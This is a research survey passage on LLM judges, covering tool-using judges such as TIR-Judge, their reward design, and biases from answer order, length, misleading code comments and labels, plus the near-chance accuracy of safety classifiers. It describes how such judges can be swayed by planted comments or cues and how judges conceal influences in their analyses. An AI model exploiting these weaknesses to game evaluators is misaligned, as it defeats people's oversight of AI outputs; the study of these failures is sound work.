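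Tools also lowered accuracy by up to 9 points on easy programming problems, where GPT-4 judges were already above 97%. On chat and safety pairs the loss was at most about 2 points, partly because the system fell back on the ordinary judge in 74% of cases. Findeis and colleagues read 30 errors the system made on these pairs after using a tool. In nine, it had picked an unsuitable tool. For some dangerous requests, for example, it fact-checked the answers and chose the more accurate one over the refusal. In 18, the ordinary judge was also wrong.

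The procedure around the tools was essential. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the interpreter and web search without it, accuracy did not clearly improve on any of four datasets, and with the longer prompt the model often failed to give its verdict in a readable form.

### How TIR-Judge works

Training might teach a judge to manage without that procedure. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge called TIR-Judge to mix written reasoning with Python code. The name stands for "tool-integrated reasoning". At step $k$ the judge $J$ does the following:

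$$(r_k, c_k) \sim J(x \oplus s_{k-1}), \qquad o_k = I(c_k), \qquad s_k = s_{k-1} \oplus r_k \oplus c_k \oplus o_k$$

Here $x$ is the instruction with its answers, $s_{k-1}$ is everything the judge has written and received so far, and $\oplus$ joins pieces of text. The judge writes reasoning $r_k$ and a piece of code $c_k$. The interpreter $I$ runs the code and returns the output $o_k$, which the judge reads before writing more code or giving its verdict. ARJudge, by contrast, fixes its questions first and answers each one once, so the result of one check can't lead to another.

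In one example, the task is to write a letter to a friend who has moved away, using only capital letters and including the letter "o" at least 40 times. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of code to count the capital "O"s in each answer and compare each answer with an all-capitals copy of itself. The code counted 58 "O"s in answer A and 60 in answer B, but only A was entirely in capitals, so the judge chose A.

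Qwen3-8B, the base model for TIR-Judge, counted the "O"s by reading the text. It counted two in "MY DEAR FRIEND", which has none, and two in a sentence of answer A that has five. Its line-by-line counts for A add up to 26, but it gave the total as 23. It counted 20 in B, judged that both answers failed, and chose B for the incorrect reason that 20 is more than 23.

Answer B failed because it contained lower-case words such as "remember", although Qwen3-8B had judged it to be all capitals. Xu and colleagues present this example as a case about counting, but both answers had enough "O"s. Code helped here as much by inspecting every character as by counting.

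### What the reward pays for

The training set has 26,361 examples, most of which ask the judge to score answers one at a time or choose between two. About 30% are mathematics problems, 25% programming, 14% other reasoning, 12% instructions with verifiable constraints, 15% general helpfulness and 4% safety. People labelled the helpfulness and safety pairs. For the constraint examples and most of the reasoning problems, Xu and colleagues had open models such as Qwen3-8B write answers, then labelled the answers using checking programs or known solutions.

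TIR-Judge learns by reinforcement learning with this reward:

$$R = R_c \times (0.1 + 0.9\,g)$$

- $R_c$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. When the judge scores answers singly, $R_c$ is 1 if the better answer gets the higher score.
- $g$ is 1 if both the format and the tool use are right, and 0 otherwise. The format is right if the verdict and any code appear between the required markers. The tool use is right if all the code runs without an error and the judge runs code at most three times.

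A correct verdict with clean code therefore earns a reward of 1. If one piece of code crashes, the same verdict earns $1 \times (0.1 + 0) = 0.1$. A wrong verdict earns 0 regardless of the code.

The gap between 0.1 and 0 matters less than it seems, because training compares each judgment with others of the same input. The judge writes eight judgments per input, and training subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four judgments earn 1, two earn 0.1 and two earn 0. The average is 0.525 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so the three groups get values of about +1.0, −0.9 and −1.1. Training makes judgments with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely, so here it discourages a correct verdict with crashing code almost as strongly as a wrong verdict. If most of the eight had been wrong, the same judgment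 could have received a positive value.

The formula doesn't reward the judge for running code in itself. On a mathematics problem, training leads the judge to use code more often only if judgments that use it are correct more often. The formula also doesn't penalize unnecessary code, as long as the code runs and the judge makes no more than three calls.

For safety and general helpfulness prompts, the researchers made the choice for the judge by counting the format as right only if it runs no code, so a correct verdict that used code earns 0.1. This rule covers about a fifth of the training examples. It saves time on prompts where code seldom helps, but it teaches the judge to recognise a kind of prompt rather than work out whether a check would be useful. For example, a user who wants advice on a difficult conversation in under 100 words is asking for general help, but code could check the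 word limit.

### With and without a teacher

A small model can't learn much from reinforcement learning if it hardly ever writes useful code. Xu and colleagues tried two ways to solve this problem. In one, TIR-Judge-Distill, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge training examples with a code tool. They trained the small model to imitate about 10,000 of Gemini's correct judgments, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

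TIR-Judge-Zero is trained without a teacher model. The model first goes through reinforcement learning, then writes four judgments of each input. The researchers keep one that is correct, well formed and free of code errors, preferring short judgments or those with the fewest code calls. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the judgments they kept, run reinforcement learning again, and repeat the cycle.

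Neither version is clearly better. When judging single answers, Zero scored higher on all six benchmarks at 4 billion parameters, while Distill scored higher on five of the six at 8 billion, by less than two points each time. Distill tended to be better at judging precise instructions, and Zero at choosing between answers to mathematics problems. Training the larger judge cost about $690 with Zero, which uses no teacher model, and $340 with Distill, which does. A developer might still choose Zero to keep data away from an outside company or because no better model exists to learn from.

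### Access compared with training

The most useful result compares the untrained Qwen3-8B without tools, the same model with a code tool, and the two trained judges. PPE is a benchmark of answer pairs with known labels, and one of its five parts uses IFEval prompts. The "IFBench" in this table is a set of 444 answer pairs, not the benchmark with 58 types of constraint. All figures are accuracies in percent:

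| Test set | Format | Qwen3-8B | With code tool | TIR-Judge-Distill | TIR-Judge-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, IFEval part | single answers | 57.4 | 34.0 | 83.0 | 77.8 |
| | pairs | 58.4 | 60.8 | 85.7 | 80.8 |
| PPE, all five parts | single answers | 61.1 | 56.7 | 71.0 | 70.3 |
| | pairs | 65.5 | 65.7 | 73.0 | 75.7 |
| IFBench | single answers | 55.9 | 27.1 | 68.4 | 66.8 |
| | pairs | 61.3 | 52.5 | 74.3 | 68.9 |
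| CodeJudgeBench | single answers | 54.9 | 45.9 | 61.9 | 60.8 |
| | pairs | 60.8 | 54.9 | 70.0 | 69.3 |
| JudgeBench | single answers | 64.9 | 59.4 | 68.2 | 67.5 |
| | pairs | 67.5 | 65.9 | 72.6 | 72.0 |

Giving Qwen3-8B access to code execution without training it to use the tool usually made it a worse judge. Access helped slightly in two of the ten rows. It lowered performance most when the model scored answers one at a time, even on the constraints that code is best at checking.

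The 34.0% is surprisingly low. Xu and colleagues give half credit for a tie, so a judge that gave every answer the same score would get 50%. Qwen3-8B must have either scored answers the wrong way round or often given no usable score. The second seems more likely, because Xu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes kept calling the tool until it hit the limit and never finished, and GPT-4o had similar trouble in the experiments by Findeis and colleagues. If so, part of the rise from 34.0% to 83.0% comes from learning to finish the evaluation. The fairer starting point is the 57.4% that Qwen3-8B scored without a tool, which leaves a gain of 20 to 26 points.

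Stronger models can benefit from a code tool without being trained as judges. Given only the tool, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 63.9% to 73.5% on the IFEval part when it scored single answers, and from 75.0% to 84.0% when it compared pairs. On RewardBench, where many pairs are about chat or safety, the tool lowered its accuracy on pairs from 93.4% to 90.1%.

The trained judges in the table also had code, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit came from code and how much from judge training in general. To find out, Xu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning on the same data without code. The judge with code was consistently more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge was slightly better on the chat and safety parts of RM-Bench. Code therefore improves accuracy beyond what text-only training achieves, at least on tasks with something definite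 to check.

Judges trained only on chat or only on reasoning did poorly on the other kinds of task. Xu and colleagues think these training sets had too few prompts that call for code.

Better verdicts also led to better answers. Xu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer each of IFEval's 541 prompts several times, then had a judge pick one answer per prompt through a knockout tournament. The model's first answers met all the constraints on 425 prompts. The answers picked by RRM-7B, a judge that reasons only in text, did so on 436, and those picked by either size of TIR-Judge-Zero did so on 465.

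### Where the gains come from

TIR-Judge improved most on material that resembles its training data, which includes 3,263 examples with verifiable constraints and 2,254 based on problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics. When the distilled judge scored single answers, its average over the five parts of PPE rose by 9.9 points. Nearly all of that gain came from the IFEval part, which rose by 25.6 points, and the MATH part, which rose by 23.9. Scores on the other three parts rose by 2.2 points for general knowledge and 2.1 for short programs, and fell by 4.2 for graduate-level science.

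Xu and colleagues removed training prompts that shared a run of eight words with a test. This prevents the judge from memorising test prompts, but it can still be trained on the same kinds of constraint, such as using a letter at least a certain number of times. As with ARJudge, high accuracy on IFEval pairs therefore doesn't show that the judge would recognise a new kind of requirement that code could check.

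IFBench is better evidence of generalization, since many of its constraints can't be checked by a program. The distilled judge gained 12.5 points there on single answers and 13.0 on pairs. But Xu and colleagues don't split the results by type of constraint, so the gains may come mainly from the checkable constraints.

Xu and colleagues don't report how often TIR-Judge ran code on each kind of prompt, or how often the code changed the verdict. Its code had few syntax errors (1.2% for Zero, compared with 5.0% for the untrained Qwen3-8B), but code that runs can still check the wrong thing. They also tested each pair in only one order, so position agreement and consistent accuracy are unknown.

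### RewardBench 2

On RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the best of four answers, Xu and colleagues report an average of 73.4% for the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero and 76.5% for Claude Opus 4, then the best model on the benchmark's leaderboard. They left out the ties domain, but the five scores they print for Claude average 75.0%, so the 76.5% figure probably includes ties. On the same five domains, the small judge was less than two points behind Claude.

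The averages hide large differences:

| Domain | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | TIR-Judge-Distill 8B | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 45.6 | 58.1 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 84.1 | 72.7 | 74.9 |
| Factuality | 64.8 | 63.8 | 82.7 |
| Focus | 89.5 | 81.4 | 86.2 |
| Safety | 82.7 | 82.0 | 89.5 |

A judge that can run Python still can't look up facts, and the small judges were 18 to 19 points behind Claude on factuality. These results are from 2025, and prompted models have since improved. In Sun and colleagues' 2026 experiments, GPT-OSS-120B without tools or a rubric beat every judge in this table on precise instructions, although their procedure may have differed.

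### Later judges that use tools

The clearest successor is *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), in which one small model checks each solution to a mathematics problem twice. The forward check works from the problem to the answer and tests whether each step follows from the last. The backward check starts from the answer and tests whether everything it depends on holds. In each check, the judge plans what to verify, works through the plan with at most three Python calls, and gives a verdict.

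The model first learned to imitate 15,000 judgments with correct verdicts, then was trained with reinforcement learning on 50,000 more examples. Its reward is simpler than TIR-Judge's, with +1 for a correct verdict, −1 for an incorrect one, no bonus for clean code and no rule against using the tool.

To test the judge, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write 128 solutions to each problem and let the judge pick one. The table shows how often the chosen solution was right:

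| Judge | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 72.4% | 51.9% |
| AgentV-RL without Python | 77.4% | 55.1% |
| AgentV-RL with Python | 79.0% | 57.4% |

The structured checking and the training account for most of the improvement: 5.0 of 6.6 points on MATH500 and 3.1 of 5.5 on Gaokao2023. Python added 1.6 points on MATH500, or eight of its 500 problems. A written solution shows its working, so a model can check much of it by reading, but it can't reliably count letters that way. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the full procedure took 323 seconds per judgment, compared with 119 for the untrained model.

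AgentV-RL made 1.6 Python calls on average when its verdict was right and 1.3 when it was wrong, but the two groups contain different problems, so this doesn't show that the extra calls helped. Its training carried over to other subjects. It judged programming solutions with 70.9% accuracy, compared with 57.1% for the untrained model. On questions that require combining several facts, it scored 66.0% and the untrained model 40.0%, but it could search the web for these questions, so access to the facts may explain much of the difference.

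Giving a judge tools without training it to use them seems to work much better when the judge needs evidence that isn't in the text. *AJ-Bench* (2026) has judges assess what an AI agent did with files, databases, office documents or web searches. Tools raised the same model's score by about 13 points on average, and weaker models with tools did about as well as the best models without them. A judge without tools may read that the agent saved a spreadsheet, but it can't open the file. Qwen3-8B, which lost accuracy when given a code tool, was judging answers it could already read in full. *OpenReward* (2025) applies TIR-Judge's approach to tasks where evidence is missing from the text. It uses reinforcement learning to train a judge to choose which tool to call next as it compares long answers whose quality depends on outside facts.

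*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares five judging systems that gather evidence or combine several checks with three trained judges that reason only in text. The first group did not consistently score higher. TIR-Judge scored 83.7% on RM-Bench, against 73.9% for the best text judge, but 66.7% on JudgeBench, against 67.7%.

However, the survey mistakenly lists the JudgeBench figure under the 8-billion-parameter judge. The figure matches the original result for the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge when scoring one answer at a time. The larger judge scored 72.0% or more when comparing pairs of answers, which puts it ahead of the text judges on all three of the survey's benchmarks.

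Even then, the text judges are a weak comparison, because the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 77.9% on RM-Bench in Xu and colleagues' tests, higher than all three of them. TIR-Judge-Zero beat that untrained model by 5.8 points on RM-Bench, 4.5 on JudgeBench and 2.1 on RewardBench. VerifiAgent, which uses fixed rules to direct an untrained Qwen3-8B to tools, scored 45.5% on JudgeBench in the survey, while Qwen3-8B without tools scored 67.5% in Xu and colleagues' tests.

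### Learning the right reason to use a tool

A judge can reach correct verdicts and still use its tools badly. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) points out that when training rewards only the final result, a useful search and a pointless one in the same successful attempt get the same credit. TIR-Judge's reward has this weakness too, since it gives 1 to a correct verdict whether the code determined the answer or counted something irrelevant.

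*Knowing When to Ask* trains a separate critic on the model's own attempts. The critic learns to predict success at each point where the model calls a tool or reads the tool's output, so training can credit each call separately. It also learned to predict, from the question alone, whether the model could answer from memory or needed a tool. Given one question of each kind, a 7-billion-parameter version ranked them correctly 93% of the time. The resulting model made 53% fewer unnecessary calls than the best comparable method. The experiments used models that answer questions, not judges, but a judge makes a similar choice when deciding whether to run code.

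Models can also learn to call a tool for the wrong reason. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers trained models that could run Python or search the web, and planted a cue associated with searching in some of the training examples. When the cue appeared in mathematics problems, where searching was no use, the share of problems on which the models searched rose by up to 39.2 percentage points. Adding a reward for using a tool only when the task needed it removed the effect. Cues associated with code had a much smaller effect, causing few unnecessary Python calls on factual questions.

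A judge could pick up a similar habit if running code was nearly always the right choice for training prompts that contained numbers or lists of rules. It might then run code because a prompt looks technical, and fail to run it when a user mentions a word limit in passing. Developers could test for this by putting the same word limit in a list of rules and in a chatty request, then comparing how often the judge runs code on each.

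## How stable verdicts are when irrelevant things change

If a judge runs code only when a prompt looks technical, its verdict depends on how the prompt looks, which shouldn't matter. A judge is *robust* to an irrelevant change, such as reordering the answers or rewording the judging prompt, if its verdict stays the same.

Robustness is separate from accuracy. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked judges whether programs were correct, with and without the added comment "correct code". With the comment, Llama-3.1-70B recognised 83.3% of correct Python programs, up from 49.0%, but only 58.1% of incorrect ones, down from 83.5%. Its average accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.7%, even though the comment is no evidence that a program works and changed at least about 30% of the verdicts. A judge can also give stable verdicts that are wrong, as PandaLM does on LLMBar.

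Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, express the distinction by writing the verdict as

$$J = f(Q, Z, C)$$

where $Q$ is how well the answers do the task, $Z$ is their irrelevant features, such as length or tone, and $C$ is the context, such as the order. A fully robust judge depends only on $Q$. Overlooking a factual mistake is an error about $Q$, while preferring a wrong answer because it cites an invented book is a bias caused by $Z$. Their benchmark covers 12 biases, with 500 answer pairs sampled for each. It measures bias only on pairs that the judge got right before the change, so that a lack of knowledge doesn't count as bias.

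### The order of the answers

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench pairs in both orders and measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3-8B. They conclude that frontier and reasoning models have systematically less position bias, but DeepSeek V3.2 had the third-largest gap and GPT-5.4 the fourth-largest, while the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini had one of the smallest.

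This measure can hide a lot of instability. Let $f_1$ be the share of pairs on which a judge picks the first answer in both orders, and $f_2$ the share on which it picks the second in both. If the judge always names a winner, then

$$\text{flip rate} = f_1 + f_2 \qquad\qquad \text{gap} = \frac{|f_1 - f_2|}{2}$$

If a judge follows position on 40% of pairs, favoring the first answer in half of them and the second in the other half, the gap between the two rates is zero. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, includes a partial example. When judges compared answers on relevance, they picked whichever answer came first in both orders on 17.9% of pairs and whichever came second on 2.9%. For naturalness, the figures were 13.2% and 8.6%. The flip rates are almost the same, at 20.8% and 21.8%, but the gap is 15 points for relevance and only 4.6 for naturalness, because the two kinds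 of failure partly cancel out.

Judges often change their verdict when the two answers swap places. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each. When the judges had to choose a winner, between 24% and 53% of their verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the setup. Tossing a coin would give 50%. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where eight judges compared answers containing advertising, the flip rate averaged 31.4%, and the best judge's was 24.4%. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini flipped 78.7% of its verdicts on one set of long answers, so it mostly chose by position there.

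When ties are allowed, a judge may call two answers equal in one order and name a winner in the other, which a count of full reversals misses. A judge can also lower its flip rate by calling difficult pairs equal.

The direction of position bias can change with the material. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini showed signs of position bias on 329 comparisons of summaries, and on 273 of them it favoured the second answer in both orders. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore can't correct for order by applying a fixed penalty to one position.

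### Length, comments and labels

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This is surprisingly low, because people often prefer longer answers and the judges matched people's choices on about 80% to 85% of these pairs, so the measure may be missing some of the effect of length.

*PRIMEAPE* tests for length bias by comparing judges with people. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less. When people called a pair a tie and the judge named a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Some of those longer answers may have been slightly better, but the result on ties is stronger evidence of length bias than a plain correlation between length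 and verdict.

For programs, it is easier to be sure that a change is irrelevant. Moon and colleagues took 200 beginner problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written program per problem. They removed the original comments and made six kinds of change that don't affect what a program does:

- A comment claiming that the code is correct made every judge more likely to accept a program. It had the largest effect among the changes that made judges more lenient.
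- A comment describing the wrong task made judges reject more programs and changed accuracy by 15.3 points on average. GPT-4o recognised 86.5% of the correct Java programs without these comments and 59.8% with them.
- A comment suggesting that a beginner wrote the code also made judges stricter, with an average change of 5.6 points. A comment crediting an expert had a weaker and less consistent effect.
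- Replacing variable names with 24 random letters usually made judges more lenient, by 4.3 points on average, although it makes the code harder for people to read.
- Adding one unused function changed accuracy by 3.1 points, in no clear direction.

Adding eight unused functions had a clearer effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of the incorrect Python programs with the added functions, up from 37% without them. The functions also made the programs about five times as long, so length may be the cause.

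Moon and colleagues then had Gemini write test cases before judging each Python program. This reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The average effect of the six changes fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points on incorrect programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. Accuracy on the unchanged programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. Running the tests would be a better safeguard, because a comment can't change what a program outputs.

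The newest judges in this study date from early 2025, and later ones that reason at length may do better. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared models with their thinking mode on and off, using 1,000 RewardBench examples. Turning it on made them more robust to every bias tested, including order and length.

A judge's written analysis may not reveal these influences. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added labels to answers, such as a source or a date. The labels often changed the verdict, but the judges seldom mentioned them in their analyses. The effect was larger for creative writing than for factual questions, while labels about ethnicity made little difference. A developer who looks for bias by reading the analyses could easily miss it.

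### The wording of the judging prompt

Measuring sensitivity to wording requires a baseline, because a judge may change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two instructions with the same meaning. It compared each judge's agreement across the two wordings with its agreement on repeated, identical prompts. If a judge agrees with itself 96% of the time on identical prompts and 90% across wordings, the change in wording accounts for the 6-point drop in agreement.

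Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop was large enough to matter by the paper's standard. The least stable task used an ordered scale. Larger models in the same family were not reliably more stable. If a judge's verdicts are inconsistent even without rewording, its agreement starts low and has less room to fall, so it can seem less sensitive to wording than a consistent judge.

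Probably no standard wording solves this. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judging prompts on six features, such as whether they tell the judge it is an expert. None consistently made different judges agree more. Even changing only the layout affected 3% to 9% of most judges' verdicts on MCJudgeBench.

### Scores that contradict comparisons

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's scores contradict its direct comparisons, using 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Llama-3.1-70B's scores conflicted with its comparisons on 23.3% of pairs.

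A judge's comparisons can also contradict one another, for example when it rates A equal to B and B equal to C but picks a winner between A and C. For Llama-3.1-70B, 15.2% of sets of five answers contained at least one contradiction.

These figures partly reflect how coarse the verdicts are. On a scale from 1 to 5, many answers get the same score, and it counts as a conflict if a direct comparison then picks a winner between them. Wang and colleagues also ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed, so some of the conflicts come from position bias.

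TrustJudge, their remedy, uses the judge's probabilities instead of just its final choice. For a single answer, the judge scores on a scale up to 100. The method calculates the expected score, as REAL does when it trains a judge, and converts it back to the original scale. Suppose that, on a smaller scale, a judge gives each of two answers a 0.6 probability of scoring 4. It gives the remaining 0.4 to a score of 5 for the first answer and 3 for the second. Both answers have 4 as their most likely score, but their expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6, so they no longer tie.

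For a comparison, TrustJudge adds up the probabilities from the two orders. If A gets 0.55 and B 0.40 in one order, and A gets 0.35 and B 0.60 in the other, B wins by 1.00 to 0.90. The usual procedure would record a tie. These are the results before and after the change:

| Judge | Scores conflict with comparisons | Contradictions among five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% |
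| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.8% → 49.3% | 64.0% → 18.5% |

The second column of results improves more, largely because most contradictions involve ties and the method breaks ties. Accuracy on pairs rose by only 1.2 points for the 70B model and by 6.9 for the smallest one. Wang and colleagues counted a tie as wrong when one response was labeled the winner, so even breaking ties at random would tend to raise accuracy. The method needs no training, but it requires the model's probabilities, which not every online service provides.

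The last row shows a Llama model retrained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. It was about twice as likely as the ordinary 8B model to give contradictory verdicts in different formats. Wang and colleagues suspect that training focused on mathematics made it worse at judging. Letting a model think before its verdict may therefore help, even though retraining it to reason can make it a worse judge.

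### Running the same judge again

Developers often set a judge's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero and expect identical verdicts every time. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested this with four judges on one cloud service. Each judge compared ten models' answers with a fixed reference answer, ten times over. The table shows how often two runs disagreed on the same comparison:

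| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |

The disagreements are concentrated in a few comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, a given pair of runs disagreed about 40% of the time. A seven-to-three split among ten runs gives 21 disagreeing pairs out of 45, or 47%, so the verdicts on these comparisons were often close to evenly split.

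Most of this variation averages out over hundreds of prompts. Gemini ranked the same models in its top one, three and five in every run. But Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Ayyagari suggests that rounding differences and the way the service groups requests may cause the variation, but did not test this. The true rates could be higher, because the experiment did not prevent the service from reusing stored verdicts.

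Repeatability is not evidence of fairness, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the steadiest judge here, but in *BayesJudge* it showed signs of position bias on 908 comparisons, and on 794 of those it favoured the second answer in both orders. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated their verdicts but also had a strong position bias.

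### Which model wrote the answer

Verdicts also vary with features of the model that wrote the answer. In Ayyagari's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. Gemini may favor its own answers, but Ayyagari had capped answer length, which cut off some of the longer answers, and the judges may have differed in how they treated those.

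Separating such a preference from real differences in quality requires trusted labels, and stronger models' answers can also be harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers to harmful requests. Four models, from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen3-32B, wrote the answers during safety tests. The study then compared the labels with verdicts from four safety judges, including LlamaGuard-3 and a fine-tuned classifier from the HarmBench benchmark.

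On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Accuracy depended on the model, the kind of harm and the testing method. When the models received the harmful requests unaltered, the HarmBench judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Moving the threshold for calling an answer harmful did not help, because the scores for harmful and harmless answers largely overlapped.

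This result doesn't show that safety judges are generally no better than chance, because the sample contained only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful before people labelled them. That left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, and kept many of the answers that mislead judges. The result still matters for safety testing, because these tests usually count an attempt as successful when a judge flags the answer. If many flagged answers are harmless, the reported success rate is too high.

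### What the remedies cost

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgements. It stops a position preference from favouring one model, but doesn't show which answer is better when the two verdicts disagree. If the verdict flips on 30% of pairs, the usual procedure counts those pairs as ties. Swapping also doesn't correct a preference for longer answers, because the same answer is longer in both orders.

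Repeating the same judgment reduces only random variation. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, which take little compute compared with training a model but a lot for a developer who uses judges every day to compare prompts.

A fixed output schema, which limits the verdict field to a few permitted values, takes very little effort to add. In Ayyagari's early test, the program couldn't read about 24% of Gemini's verdicts. Gemini had a very small reasoning allowance and sometimes appeared to repeat itself until it reached the length limit. The schema reduced the failures to almost zero. Such formats can affect a model's reasoning, so Ayyagari kept the explanation before the verdict.

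A panel requires one judgment per member and helps only if the members make different mistakes. The leading judges on RuVerBench mostly made different mistakes, but the safety judges often made the same ones. Averaging the safety judges' scores produced no clear relationship with the human ratings, and on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. For at least three of the four, accuracy fell to between 17% and 30% on answers that all the other judges got wrong.

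### Training a judge to be consistent

*FairJudge*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, describes a judge trained specifically for stability. Its 8-billion-parameter version starts from Qwen3-VL-8B and goes through three stages:

1. The model imitates judgments that include a rubric, reasoning and a verdict, so that it learns to apply stated criteria.
2. It trains with DPO on pairs of judgments. The better judgment follows the rubric when the answers' order, length or format changes, and the worse one reacts to the change.
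3. Reinforcement learning rewards correct judgments of both pairs and single answers, with the aim of making the two formats agree.

In the third stage, the reward for a comparison is 2 if the verdict matches the order of two reference scores, $g_1$ and $g_2$, and 0 otherwise. If the references are 8 and 6, choosing the first answer earns 2 and calling a tie earns 0. For a single score $s$, the reward is

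$$R = \max(0,\ 2 - |g_1 - s|)$$

so a score of 7 earns 1 when the reference is 8. Neither reward compares the judge's own score with its own pairwise choice. The two become more consistent only because both move closer to the same references.

Compared with 60.6% for the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B, FairJudge's scores and comparisons agreed in 65.5% of cases, the best result in the paper. They still contradicted each other in about a third of cases. The test set also comes from the same process as the training data. Agreement with its reference verdicts rose by a similar amount, from 66.4% to 71.5%, so greater accuracy may explain much of the gain in consistency.

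On PandaLM's human labels, agreement rose from 69.6% to 76.8%, and leaving out any one stage lowered it by 1.1 to 2.8 points. But these tests measure accuracy, and the paper's tables don't show how often the verdict changes when the answers are swapped or lengthened. The results therefore don't establish that the second stage reduced biases toward answer order or length.

In a related approach, Zhou and colleagues create worse answers with misleadingly attractive features and train judges to reject them. They report that this training reduces bias with little loss of general judging ability.

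### Are fine-tuned judges steadier than prompted ones?

Judge training seems to help most when the training data vary the feature in question or reward the same judgment across formats. But it doesn't always help. Flex-Judge, another fine-tuned judge in the FairJudge comparison, was only 46.0% consistent between formats, while the seven general models ranged from 48.5% to 60.6%. On Auto-J's test, ARJudge gave the same verdict in both answer orders more often than its untrained base model did, but it also had a second model to review its analyses.

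The evidence on style is contradictory. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), JudgeLM gave higher scores to models trained on biased answers than to models trained on clean ones, possibly because it favored wordiness and references that sounded authoritative. A prompted GPT judge gave higher scores to the models trained on clean answers. But according to another passage in the paper, both judges scored the models trained on clean answers highest.

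Judges of all types can still be deliberately manipulated, and prompt templates matter greatly, although *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found the fine-tuned JudgeLM-13B comparatively robust.

The safety judges were fine-tuned too, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test prompted general models on the same answers, so it can't show whether fine-tuned or prompted judges are steadier. A fair comparison would test one base model with and without judge training, changing one irrelevant feature at a time. It would also have to report accuracy, since training can make a judge steadier by teaching it to make the same mistake every time.

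## What can be inferred from a judge's scores

Running a judge repeatedly doesn't remove its systematic errors, even if the developer divides the runs among answers as efficiently as Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) propose in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*. To conclude from a judge's verdicts that a model gets 70% of answers right, a developer needs to know how often the judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones.

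### Agreement and chance

The usual evidence for a judge is the share of answers on which it agrees with a person. Suppose a person and a judge each pass 90% of a model's answers. If the judge picked its 90% at random, the two would both pass 81% of the answers and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82%. An agreement of 85% is barely better than that. Scott's pi corrects for this by putting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1:

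$$\pi = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}, \qquad A_{\text{chance}} = m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

Here $A$ is the observed agreement and $m$ is the average of the two pass rates. In the example, pi is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.17.

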